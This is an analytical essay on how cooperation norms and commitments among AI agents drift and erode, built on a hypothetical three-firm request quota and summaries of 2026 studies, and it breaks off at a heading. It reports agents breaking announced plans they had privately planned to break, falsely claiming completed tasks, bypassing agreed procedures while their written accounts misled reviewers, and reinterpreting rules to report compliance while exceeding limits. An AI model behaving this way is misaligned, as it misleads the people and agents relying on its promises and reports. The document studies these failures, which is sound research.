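# Norm drift and commitment erosion in cooperation among AI agents

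## Norms, conventions and commitments among AI agents

Cooperation among AI agents can weaken through norm drift and commitment erosion even while the agreed rules stay formally in place. Norm drift is a gradual change in what a group treats as required or allowed, without any decision to change the rule. Commitment erosion is a gradual decline in how much a commitment influences what agents do, while the commitment remains in force. Both concepts draw on work that predates today's AI systems. Philosophers and economists developed theories of convention and social norms for human groups, and from the early 1990s computer scientists developed a formal account of what one software agent can owe another.

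For example, three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, might each run an AI agent that sends requests to the same online database of freight prices. The database can handle 120 requests a minute and slows down for everyone above that. The agents agree that each will send at most 30 a minute "except for urgent work", which leaves 30 a minute for urgent requests. The database can still handle the load if one agent doubles its rate, since the total is then 120, but if two agents double at once, the total reaches 150 and the database slows down for everyone.

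Besides the limit itself, the agents share a way of counting requests, an expectation that the others will hold back, and a promise that each made to the other two. Any of these can weaken without anyone proposing to scrap the limit. For example, nobody has defined "urgent" or settled who decides what qualifies. And when the service runs smoothly at 100 requests a minute, an agent that sent 40 of them can reasonably argue that its extra ten did no harm.

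The service could refuse the thirty-first request, but then the agents would have little left to agree on. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Munindar Singh uses the term "regimentation" for designs in which an engineer forces every module to behave correctly, and he thinks such designs generally don't need commitments. But a hard cap would also block urgent requests, because the service cannot distinguish them from the rest. In addition, no single engineer controls all three agents, and Singh considers commitments most useful in that setting.

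An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on its own to reach a goal, a definition that follows *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025). The agents discussed here usually run on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Other software supplies memory, planning and tools, such as a database query tool, and the agent is the model and this software together. Alder and Birch could rent the same model and still have agents that behave quite differently, because the agents' instructions, tools and stored notes differ.

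### Conventions

Before the agents can limit themselves to 30 requests a minute, they need a common way of counting. A clock count resets to zero at the start of each minute, while a rolling count covers the previous 60 seconds. An agent using the clock count could send 30 requests in the last second of one minute and 30 in the first second of the next without exceeding its limit, but an agent using the rolling count would count 60. The rolling count is perhaps slightly better at preventing bursts, but each agent mainly needs all three to use the same method.

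The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 theory of convention on situations like this, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view. He starts from coordination problems, where people want to match their actions and there is more than one good way to do it. In the simplest version, two parties get 1 each if they choose alike and 0 if they don't, whichever option they pick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition in full. A regularity in how a group behaves in some recurrent situation is a convention if:

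- everyone conforms to it, and everyone expects everyone else to;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone wants everyone to conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- there is some rival regularity, incompatible with the actual one, that everyone would want to follow on the same terms.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The definition includes the rival regularity because conventions are arbitrary. For example, people could have driven on the other side of the road.

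Lewis later relaxed "everyone" to "almost everyone", but critics still find the definition too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Margaret Gilbert, in which a social circle has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though few members still send them. Lewis has to deny that this convention exists. Gilbert's objection has some force when the subject is erosion, because under Lewis's definition a practice that has mostly lapsed is no longer a convention, so there is no longer a standard for anyone to fall short of.

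Conventions also settle what messages mean. In Singh's example, a price quote from a stockbroker is normally the last price at which the share traded, while a quote from a merchant is an offer to sell. Convention also determines how long the offer lasts, perhaps 30 days between businesses or a minute for an airline ticket. The meaning of "urgent" in the quota agreement depends on the same kind of shared understanding, which three firms in different trades may not have.

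### Norms

Once everyone counts requests by the clock, an agent gains nothing by counting another way, but an agent with a backlog does gain by sending 50 requests while the others keep to the limit of 30. Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, reserves the term "social norm" for rules that govern situations like the second, where interests conflict but everyone could be better off through restraint.

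By her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a given type of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that enough others follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, the belief that enough others expect the member to follow it too. For some members, the normative expectation is sufficient only if those others may also punish or reward. In the quota case, Alder's agent holds to 30 because it believes that Birch and Cedar are doing so and expect Alder to do the same. If it stopped believing either of these things, its preference would change.

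For Bicchieri, a norm exists as long as enough members of a group have the conditional preference, but the group follows it only when enough of them also believe that the conditions hold. So a norm can exist and be known to everyone, yet not be followed because each member thinks the others have given up on it. Members can also differ in how many others must comply before they will. In a group of three, one agent might continue as long as a single partner complies, while another might insist on both.

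The rule also applies only in a certain type of situation, so people can avoid it without breaking it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt. This let them avoid owing favours without violating the norm of returning them. An agent can avoid the quota in much the same way by keeping its work within the agreement's exception for "urgent work".

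A rule that an agent follows no matter what others do falls outside this definition. If Cedar's owner has instructed its agent never to exceed 30, the agent's conduct looks the same as Alder's until someone stops complying.

Bicchieri's account of norms relies on expectations and preferences, but applying it to AI agents does not require a theory of machine minds. She offers it as a rational reconstruction, not a description of conscious thought, and treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions to act in certain ways. An experimenter can test for these dispositions by changing what an agent reads about its partners and seeing whether it still holds back when it learns that the others do not.

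### Commitments

A norm belongs to a group. A commitment runs from one party to another. In older AI research the word meant a single agent's attachment to its own plan, and Singh distinguishes that psychological sense from the social sense, in which a debtor owes something to a creditor. The standard notation, as Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, present it, is:

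C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. (The technical literature calls these the consequent and the antecedent.) One piece of the quota agreement then reads:

C(Alder, Birch, Birch accepts the same limit, Alder sends at most 30 non-urgent requests a minute)

Writing it this way requires a choice that the agreed English wording leaves open. Here the exception is part of the result, so urgent requests don't count towards the 30 and the limit on ordinary ones always applies. But "except for urgent work" could also be part of the condition, so that the limit applies only in minutes when Alder has nothing urgent to do. Alder could then send any number of ordinary requests in any minute when it also sends an urgent one.

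An agreement is a set of commitments that the parties have accepted towards one another. Each of the three agents has committed to each of the other two to keep to the limit, which makes six commitments. These can end separately, so if Birch releases Alder from its commitment, Alder still owes it to Cedar to keep to the limit.

A commitment passes through a series of states. The table applies the life cycle to Alder's commitment to Birch.

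| Event | Who brings it about | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | Debtor | The commitment exists but is not yet due | Alder offers to keep to 30 if Birch will |
| Made due ("detached") | Whoever makes the condition true | The debtor now owes the result | Birch accepts |
| Fulfilled | Usually the debtor | The commitment ends with the debtor in good standing | Alder keeps to the limit until the agreed end date |
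| Cancelled | Debtor | Before the due point it ends without fault; afterwards it counts as violated | Alder withdraws its offer before Birch replies, or pulls out a month after |
| Released | Creditor | The commitment ends without fault | Birch tells Alder that the limit no longer matters to it |
| Delegated | Debtor | A new debtor takes over | Alder passes its price queries to a contractor's agent |
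| Violated | Debtor | A result that was due does not come about | Alder settles at 45 ordinary requests a minute |

Under the rules Meneguzzi and colleagues set out, a debtor who cancels a commitment before its condition holds terminates it, while one who cancels afterwards violates it. At that later stage, only the creditor can release the debtor. According to Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a debtor who delegates a commitment remains ultimately responsible for it, so if the contractor's agent floods the service, Birch can still complain to Alder.

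The basic form suits one-off results such as a delivery or a payment. A quota has to be maintained over time, and *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, introduces a separate type for such cases. In a maintenance commitment, the debtor keeps a condition true until a closing condition is met, for instance keeping a lawn green until the end of the year. If the condition fails, the debtor has to restore it. The debtor violates the commitment if the condition has failed and the debtor sees no prospect of restoring it, or if the debtor cancels a commitment already due. Under this definition, a minute at 35 followed by a return to 30 does not violate the quota. Parties who want any minute above 30 to be a violation must write a separate commitment for each minute. Most people who agree to "at most 30 a minute" have probably not thought about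 which of the two they mean.

Making the commitments conditional on acceptance of the agreement, as above, avoids a problem that arises when each is conditional on the other agent's compliance. Suppose Alder commits to keep to the limit in a given minute if Birch does, and Birch commits to do so if Alder does. Such pairs are common in business protocols, according to *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008). But if both agents exceed the limit in the same minute, neither condition is met, so neither agent has violated its commitment.

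Commitments do not depend on what either party privately believes or wants. In Singh's example, an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to giving every ticket holder a seat, but it cannot have the goal of boarding all of them. Singh also rejects the idea that a commitment consists of mutual belief, an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs. Parties who exchange messages with unpredictable delays cannot in general build up such a series, and a buyer can still file a complaint when one of those beliefs is missing. Singh's concept is easier to apply to AI agents than Bicchieri's because the evidence for a commitment is public, consisting of who told what to whom and under which conventions of meaning.

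It also means that a commitment can outlast a norm. If all three agents stop expecting restraint from one another, nobody follows the norm any longer, but the six commitments still exist and anyone can read them in the messages.

### Why keeping an agreement can pay

An agent that gains by exceeding the limit needs a reason to stay within it. Game theorists usually study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. This example leaves Cedar out for now. The numbers show the value of the work each agent gets done in one round, with Alder's first. They are illustrative and aren't based on the service's capacity.

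| | Birch keeps to the limit | Birch exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps to the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder exceeds it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, Alder does better by exceeding the limit whatever Birch does. Alder gets 5 instead of 3 if Birch keeps to the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch exceeds it. Birch faces the same choice, so both exceed the limit and get 1 each, though both could have had 3 by keeping to it.

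The calculation changes when the agents interact repeatedly. Suppose each agent follows a harsh policy of keeping to the limit until the other exceeds it, then exceeding it in every later round. Let w be the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the present one. It lies between 0 and 1 and can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be a next round, or both. A round two steps away has weight w², and so on.

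If Alder always keeps to the limit, it gets

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

If it exceeds the limit now, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).

Keeping to the limit is at least as good when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiply both sides by 1 − w, and this becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-time gain from exceeding the limit. The denominator is the difference between an agent's best possible payoff in a round and its payoff in a round of mutual retaliation. With w at 0.9, keeping to the limit is worth 30 and exceeding it is worth 14. With w at 0.4, keeping to the limit is worth 5 and exceeding it is worth about 5.67, so the agreement fails even though both agents understand what they are losing.

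This result holds only if Birch notices the excess at once and regards it as a violation, which the urgency clause makes uncertain. The agents must also not know which round is the last. If they both know, neither has anything to lose by exceeding the limit in that round, and strict reasoning then leads them to exceed it in every earlier round too. Bicchieri notes that self-interested players may still cooperate for a while if they are unsure whether the others are all rational and selfish. A high w does not guarantee cooperation either, because two agents that both exceed the limit in every round are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by holding back alone. If Cedar is included again, permanent retaliation by Birch also slows the service for Cedar, which did nothing wrong. Milder policies exist, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, and the parties can design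 their sanctions more carefully.

In the repeated game, an agent's preferences stay the same, and the prospect of later rounds restrains it. Bicchieri describes how a norm can instead change the preferences themselves. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation likes mutual restraint best, then mutual excess, then exceeding alone, and likes being the only one who holds back least. If the same four numbers are assigned in that order (5, 3, 1, 0) and p is the chance that the other agent keeps to the limit, then keeping to it is worth 5p in a single round and exceeding it is worth p + 3(1 − p). Restraint is therefore at least as good when p is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. The agent doesn't need a second round to justify restraint, but it does need confidence in its partner. If a few bad minutes push p below that level, even a sincere follower of the norm will exceed the limit.

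### Rules that agents read

The points so far apply to any kind of agent. Agents built on language models differ from the older software for which Singh and others devised their notation, mainly in how they apply a rule when making a decision. A conventional program might store the quota as a counter that it compares with 30, and the comparison works the same way every time. A language-model agent typically stores the rule as a sentence. At each step, the surrounding software assembles a text from the agent's instructions, its notes and the latest messages, and the model generates the next action from that text. The model therefore reads "except for urgent work" again at each step, along with whatever else the text contains.

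Memory also works through text. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so in a long job the software drops older material or replaces it with a summary. Suppose Alder's agent made its promise on Monday and by Thursday its notes read "about 30/min, flexible if urgent". The agent would then treat that note as the agreement when making Thursday's decisions.

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply the debtor-and-creditor form to language-model agents and ask whether an agent's tools, memory and running schedule allow it to do what it has promised. A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it cannot keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow, and an agent with no record of the requests it has already sent this minute cannot reliably keep to a limit of 30 a minute. Tang and colleagues point out that the people who deploy a model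 almost never tell it whether it will run again after the current exchange, so an agent may promise to watch its request rate all week without that information. Agents may also fail to keep promises that were within their power.

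## What counts as erosion: drift, breach, release and amendment

The quota agreement between Alder, Birch and Cedar consists of its wording ("at most 30 a minute, except for urgent work") and a shared understanding of that wording, meaning what each agent would count as a violation and expects the other two to count as one. Their practice, the number of requests they send, is separate from the agreement. Wording, understanding and practice may all match on the first day, but any of them can then change while the others stay the same.

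The agents' messages record the words of the agreement, and the database's log records the practice. Understanding is harder to observe, because it appears only in what agents say about particular cases and in what they object to. With language-model agents, an experimenter can test it fairly directly by copying an agent together with its current notes and asking the copy whether 40 ordinary requests in a minute would violate the agreement. The experimenter can then ask the same question of a new copy made a month later. The agent may not act the way its copy answers, but if the answer changes, the understanding has probably changed too.

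### Which part changes, and who decides

In a breach, one agent violates the commitment as the parties understand it at the time, while the wording and that understanding stay the same. A release, normally by the creditor, ends the debtor's obligation, though the original wording may remain in the messages. In an amendment, the parties openly change the rule by a procedure they accept, and their understanding and practice are supposed to follow the new wording.

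In norm drift, a group's understanding of a norm changes without anyone deciding to change it, while the wording stays the same. The group's practice usually changes too. In commitment erosion, agents keep their commitments less and less often. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If all three agents still call 40 a violation but send 40 more often every week, their commitments are eroding although the norm has not drifted. If they slowly come to treat 25 as the limit because each leaves a safety margin, the norm has drifted but their commitments have not eroded.

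The table applies these definitions to four cases, all involving ordinary requests.

| Case | Words | Shared understanding | Practice | Who decided | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder secretly settles at 40 | 30 | 30 | Alder at 40 | Alder | Breach |
| All three come to send 40 and none objects | 30 | Unclear | All at 40 | Nobody | Norm drift if they now accept 40, otherwise breach by all three |
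| Alder and Birch agree on 40 without telling Cedar | 30, plus a private deal for 40 | Split | Alder and Birch at 40 | Alder and Birch | Release between the two, breach towards Cedar |
| All three vote for 40 | 40 | 40 | Up to 40 | All three | Amendment |

In the first case, Alder hides its extra ten requests, so it presumably still understands the limit as 30. Erosion is a pattern over time, so a single breach does not count as erosion. But if Alder kept to the limit for a month, then exceeded it in 5% of minutes and later in 20%, its commitments would be eroding through a series of breaches.

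The second case is the hardest to classify. The agents may all have come to accept 40, each may think that 30 is still the rule and that it alone is exceeding it, or they may have no way to see one another's counts. Three agents at 40 add up to 120 requests a minute, exactly what the database can handle, so nothing slows down and nobody has a reason to check. The agents have lost only the 30 requests a minute that the agreement kept free for urgent work. Their silence leaves all six commitments in force, because a release requires an act by the creditor.

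When Alder and Birch make a private deal, they end two of the six commitments, the ones they owe each other. Each still owes Cedar the old limit and is now breaking it. Cedar still owes both of them a limit of 30. With Cedar at 30, the total is 110, so Cedar will probably not notice until it has more than ten urgent requests in a minute.

A unanimous vote amends the agreement even if the agreement has no amendment procedure, because the creditor of each of the six commitments has consented. A two-to-one vote would not be enough unless the agents had already accepted majority rule, because the outvoted agent has not released anyone. An amendment can still be a bad idea. This one uses up the spare capacity just as the silent change did, but the agents chose it, and anyone can find the decision in the messages.

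### The baseline problem

The definition of breach depends on the parties' understanding at the time, which makes change hard to measure. Suppose a monitor counts the breaches that the agents report. In the first month, the others complain whenever someone sends 40. By the sixth month, they all consider 40 normal and complain about nothing. The count has dropped to zero only because the standard has moved. To measure drift, an observer needs a fixed baseline, which could come from the original text, the original intent or the parties' present consent.

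Under the original text, three agents at 40 are each 10 over the limit. The main advantage of using the text is that anyone can check this. But the text doesn't specify everything, such as how the agents count requests, and it can go out of date. If the operator doubled the database's capacity to 240, an agent sending 40 would still be 10 over the limit, though it would be hard to say what harm it did.

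Judging by original intent works better when circumstances change. If the parties wanted to keep the database from slowing down, 40 each is acceptable even at the old capacity, but not if they also wanted room for urgent work. So even a nine-word agreement can have purposes that support different answers, and the three firms may not have shared them. Cedar may rarely send more than 20 requests and may have wanted the limit mainly to restrain the other two. Evidence of intent also tends to come late, from agents that now have an interest in the answer.

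The argument for using present consent as the baseline is that the agreement belongs to the parties. They could vote for 40 tomorrow, so it seems odd to hold them to a number none of them wants. But if the baseline moves whenever the agents get used to something, measured drift will always be close to zero. Silence is also weak evidence of consent, since an agent whose notes no longer contain the number 30 wouldn't know there was a change to object to.

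An observer can avoid much of the difficulty by asking separately whether the agents have drifted from their original agreement and whether anyone has cause to complain. Answering the first question requires the original text and a record of how the parties understood it at the start. The second depends partly on consent. Three agents that send 40 requests, and would all vote for 40 if asked, have drifted from their agreement without wronging one another, and the sensible remedy is to ask them and record the answer. A researcher who reports drift should name the baseline, because the same request log can show an excess of ten or none, depending on the baseline.

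### Announcements that may never have been binding

Several studies from 2026 found that AI agents broke their word at high rates. In most of the experiments, the agents had no firm commitment that could erode, so those results don't show erosion.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six standard games, each played once in groups of three to five. The prompt included what the model had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and the model then chose its actual move. Averaged across models, the move differed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

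The researchers also sorted the departures by who gained from them. When a model could gain by departing without hurting the group, it did so 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% when its gain would hurt the group. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, for example, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5. When two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can back out and gain 1 without hurting anyone, but if both back out, everyone loses 5. The calculation assumes that the other players do what they announced, which the models in this study often didn't.

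The experimenters assigned these announcements to the models so that every model would face the same choices. They attached no penalty to departing from an announcement and told each model to maximise its payoff. It is therefore doubtful that the models had promised anything. A second model graded 20,428 explanations of moves that departed from the announcements, and most showed little or no recognition that the player was going back on its word. Shi and colleagues interpret this as unreflective pursuit of payoff, although they had asked for only brief reasoning. A one-round game also cannot show a decline.

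The group's second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let agents write their own announcements and play for ten rounds. It used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after reading the earlier ones, and then chose its move in secret. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness, and these ratings went into the next round's planning.

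The table shows how often agents departed from their announcements in the first and tenth rounds, in groups where all five agents ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (diners split the bill equally) | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
| El Farol Bar (worth going only if under half go) | 46% → 43% | 39% → 27% | 100% → 99% |
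| Tragedy of the Commons (overfishing empties the lake) | 86% → 71% | 95% → 41% | 31% → 7% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |
| Public Goods (the group shares a pool of contributions) | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 57% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% |

Erosion would appear as a low rate followed by a clearly higher one, and only GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma fits that pattern. In every other case, the rate was high from the start, fell, or stayed about the same.

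Agents also planned most of their broken announcements, with about four in five departures across the 18 combinations already appearing in the agent's private plan. The share was almost 100% for GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma but about a third in the El Farol game, where the paper's introduction wrongly puts it above 96%. The researchers caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. They also showed each agent its own plan again before it announced and before it moved, which probably helped it stick to the plan. Still, when an agent plans in the first round to say one thing and do another, its commitment has not faded over time. The agent is in breach from the start if the group's conventions make announcements binding, and otherwise it has no commitment to break.

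To interpret a gap between what agents announce and what they do, one has to know which of the two changed and in which direction. A closer match does not always mean more cooperation. By the end of the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 agents almost always did what they announced, but their payoffs had fallen to about 5, the payoff when nobody contributes. They had apparently stopped promising contributions. The Claude agents' payoffs rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so they were contributing more. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, breaking 98% of their announcements. They earned 2.99 each, almost exactly the 3.00 they would get from full cooperation.

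The experiment also mixed models within a group. In the Diner's Dilemma, a diner who orders the expensive dish while the other four order the cheap one earns 6.80, and the others earn 1.80 each. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 a round, and the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to incompatible interpretations of announcements. Llama tended to choose the cheap dish when the others announced it, as if their announcements were binding. GPT and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk, game theorists' term for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody.

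The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten, so they are not a case of drift. A shared understanding can drift only if the agents start with one, and these groups apparently did not. The explanation has weak points. Llama relied on other agents' announcements but broke about half of its own in these two groups. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT agents, so the disadvantage depends on the make-up of the group as well as on the model.

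### Promises an agent could not keep

An agent can also fail to keep a promise because it never had the means. Tang and colleagues tested this by giving four small open-weight models 293 requests such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". When the models had no tools and no information about their own situation, 45.9% of responses failed. In 37.2% the model promised something it could not do, and in another 8.7% it claimed to have done something it had not. The automatic checker flagged too many failures compared with human labels, but even the most cautious correction leaves a failure rate of 31.5%. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4% of cases, though it judged its own replies.

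Adding a scheduling tool reduced the small models' failure rate to 14.8%. The models didn't use the tool for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. When a model had no tools, telling it plainly when it would run and what it would remember cut the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%, but this made no difference once the model had a scheduler.

When a promised reminder never arrives, it was already going to fail when the agent replied, because of the agent's setup or because the agent didn't call the tool, though to the user it looks as if the agent forgot overnight. Like Singh's overbooked airline, the agent is a debtor that still owes the result, but it did not keep the promise for a time before failing. The creditors in this study were human users, so the rates may differ when one agent makes a promise to another.

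### Promises dropped on the wrong person's word

An agent may also accept a release from someone who has no right to give it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace chat in which an assistant has promised a team member to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Someone later cancels the request. Under the researchers' rule, only the creditor (the team member who was promised the action), a person the creditor has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant, so rank alone is not enough.

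The larger models often obeyed the wrong person. With no stated policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after an ordinary colleague told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. The two models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, in 31% and 17% of runs, so the colleague's message does not explain every case. Some smaller models made the opposite mistake and acted on promises that had been cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the task in 69% of runs after the creditor cancelled it directly, typically acknowledging the cancellation and then acting anyway a few steps later. When the creditor cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two-thirds of runs.

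A policy paragraph stating who may cancel a promise largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person. It did not stop the smaller models from carrying out promises that had been validly cancelled. Having the agent record its promises and any changes in a ledger made this less common. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 67% to 6%. But without the policy, the five models given a ledger also recorded invalid cancellations as releases in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

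The same thing could happen to the quota. Cedar can tell Alder to ignore the limit this week, but Alder still owes it to Birch to keep to it. If Alder notes "limit lifted" and starts sending 50, anyone who later reads the notes will see what looks like a valid release. The assistants in the experiment dropped their promises after a single message, so these were mistaken cancellations and not gradual erosion. The promises that disappeared without any cancellation are closer to gradual erosion, but each run covered only one promise over 10 or 29 steps. Some of them also disappeared because one type of request left out information the assistant needed.

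### Agreeing to a method and not using it

People often tell an AI agent how to do a task as well as what to produce. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models said about such instructions with records of their actions. In the main experiment, a model had to check 50 files by opening them one at a time, but it also had a tool for reading them in a batch. In 60 sessions with the default wording, none of the six models followed the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions and then bypassed it each time.

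The zero compliance rate depends heavily on the conditions. When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied every time, Llama 3.3 70B complied 10% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. Removing the batch tool raised compliance to 74.7%. Shin describes the default wording as "check these files". If the models were given no other instruction about the method, they had hardly committed to anything. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and the models it tested are old by late 2026.

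The models complied after a single correction in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it, which suggests their earlier behavior was a default habit more than an eroded commitment. Those corrected sessions could be a good starting point for studying erosion, because they begin with the compliance that the default sessions lack. An experimenter could give the models hundreds more files and see whether they keep complying.

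Shin's results also suggest that an agent's own account is a poor measure of what it does. Nine people read only the models' written output and judged whether each model had followed the procedure. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed it. Language models acting as judges were 40% to 53% accurate on average across the wider set, while automatic checks of the action records were at least 95% accurate.

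### What a study of erosion has to show

To claim erosion, an experimenter must show that an agent accepted a commitment, kept it at first, and later kept it less well, with no valid release or amendment in between. The experimenter should record at the start how the parties understand the commitment, using test cases like the one about 40 requests. Otherwise an initial disagreement about its meaning can look like a later change.

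The initial compliance has to come when the agent has something to gain from breaking its word. An agent with only 20 requests to send would stay within a limit of 30 even without an agreement. A decline in compliance is also easy to misread, because the agent may simply have something to gain more often. Suppose Alder exceeds the limit in half of the minutes when it has more than 30 ordinary requests waiting, and never otherwise. If such busy minutes make up 10% of the first week and 60% of the sixth, violations rise from 5% of all minutes to 30%, even though Alder still responds to a backlog in the same way.

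Counting only busy minutes removes that error. Better still, the experimenter can also run a second agent that has the same model, tools and backlog but never made the promise. Suppose this comparison agent sends more than 30 in 90% of busy minutes throughout, while Alder does so in 10% in the first week and 60% in the sixth. The promise then reduced the rate by 80 percentage points at first and by only 30 at the end. This reduction is a reasonable measure of how much the commitment affects conduct, and erosion is a fall in it.

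To rule out release and amendment, the experimenter has to read the messages and check who sent them. A "limit lifted" note is not enough to establish either, as the ledger experiment shows. The experimenter also has to check the agreement's end date, since an agent that sends 40 after it expires is not violating anything.

Of all the results above, GPT-5.2's play in the Volunteer's Dilemma comes closest to passing. The agents kept 90% of their announcements in the first round and about two-thirds from the fourth round on, and only 4.5% of the departures appeared in their private plans. But Shi and colleagues counted every change of mind, so a player that announced it would not volunteer and then volunteered also counts as breaking its word. The temptation to back out also varied with what the other players announced, and the instructions did not make announcements binding. A proper test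 would tell all five agents that announcements are promises, give them the same temptation in every round, and run for much longer than ten rounds.

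## How agreed rules are reinterpreted

The meaning of an agreement can change while its words stay the same, because words never settle every case in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the "open texture" of rules, a phrase he took from Friedrich Waismann. In Hart's 1958 example, a rule forbids vehicles in a public park. A family car clearly falls within the core meaning of "vehicle", but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where the word alone does not decide whether the rule applies. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that rule-makers cannot close this gap because they cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not yet decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Nobody has to weigh a child's fun against the quiet of the park until a child arrives with an electric toy car.

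Lon Fuller answered Hart's park example in 1958 with the case of veterans who want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the ban on vehicles was meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that readers rely on a rule's purpose even in the core cases. If he is right, a numerical limit is as open to reinterpretation as a verbal one. An agent might decide that the limit of 30 requests a minute exists to keep the database fast, notice that total traffic is only 60, and send 50.

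### How "urgent" could widen

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar at first all took "urgent work" to mean price queries about goods already waiting at a loading dock, but never wrote this down. Their agents keep a shared file of working notes that any agent can edit. The meaning could change as follows.

1. A storm closes a port overnight, and Birch's agent needs new prices for 600 shipments by noon. None of the goods has reached a dock, but any shipment without a new route by noon will be days late.
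2. Birch's agent reads the clause broadly, treats the queries as urgent and sends 70 a minute for a short time.
3. It adds a note to the shared file: "Port closure: repricing due the same day counts as urgent."
4. A month later, an agent tidies the file and shortens the note to "Same-day deadlines count as urgent."
5. Alder's agent, which now has a long backlog, checks what counts as urgent. It finds the note, which answers the question, and doesn't look at the agreement, which does not.
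6. Cedar's agent does the same. All three now apply the broad reading, and any new agent learns it as the rule.

Price queries often have same-day deadlines. Suppose each of the three agents now sends 45 requests a minute, and 20 of them are due that day. Each agent counts only the other 25 as ordinary requests and concludes that it is five under the limit of 30. Under the first reading, each is 15 over. Together they send 135 requests a minute, which slows the database for everyone, but all three report full compliance.

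Rereading the agreement at step 5 would not have helped much, because "except for urgent work" fits both interpretations. The agents had lost the original understanding and could have recovered it only from a record of how the parties judged particular cases at the start.

### Clarification, motivated reading and copying error

Birch's agent may have made an honest clarification. The rule left the case open, and the agent settled it as it thought the other parties would have wanted. It would have accepted the same reading from Cedar. In a motivated reading, an agent chooses an interpretation because the result suits it. A copying error involves no judgment about the rule. At step 4, an agent cut the mention of the port closure only to save space, and the exception, which had covered a rare emergency, then covered an everyday event.

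The same request log could fit all three explanations, but an experimenter can separate them. To detect a motivated reading, the experimenter gives copies of Alder's agent the same case twice, once with Alder asking for the exception and once with Cedar asking. If the copies accept the broad reading 90% of the time for Alder and 40% of the time for Cedar, the 50-point gap measures how much Alder's own interest affects the answer. An honest reader would accept it equally often for both. To find copying errors, the experimenter compares successive versions of the note and checks whether the meaning changed when someone was rewriting it or deciding a new case.

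The direction of a change also helps distinguish motivated readings, which favour the reader, from copying errors, which can go either way. For example, a summary makes the rule stricter if it drops "except for urgent work" and looser if it drops the port closure.

Agents can also loosen a rule in response to feedback. Luo, Fu and colleagues found in *PROVE* (2026) that when agents were repeatedly told that following a shared rule had given the wrong verdict, they talked themselves into a looser reading of the rule before departing from it.

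### What retelling removes

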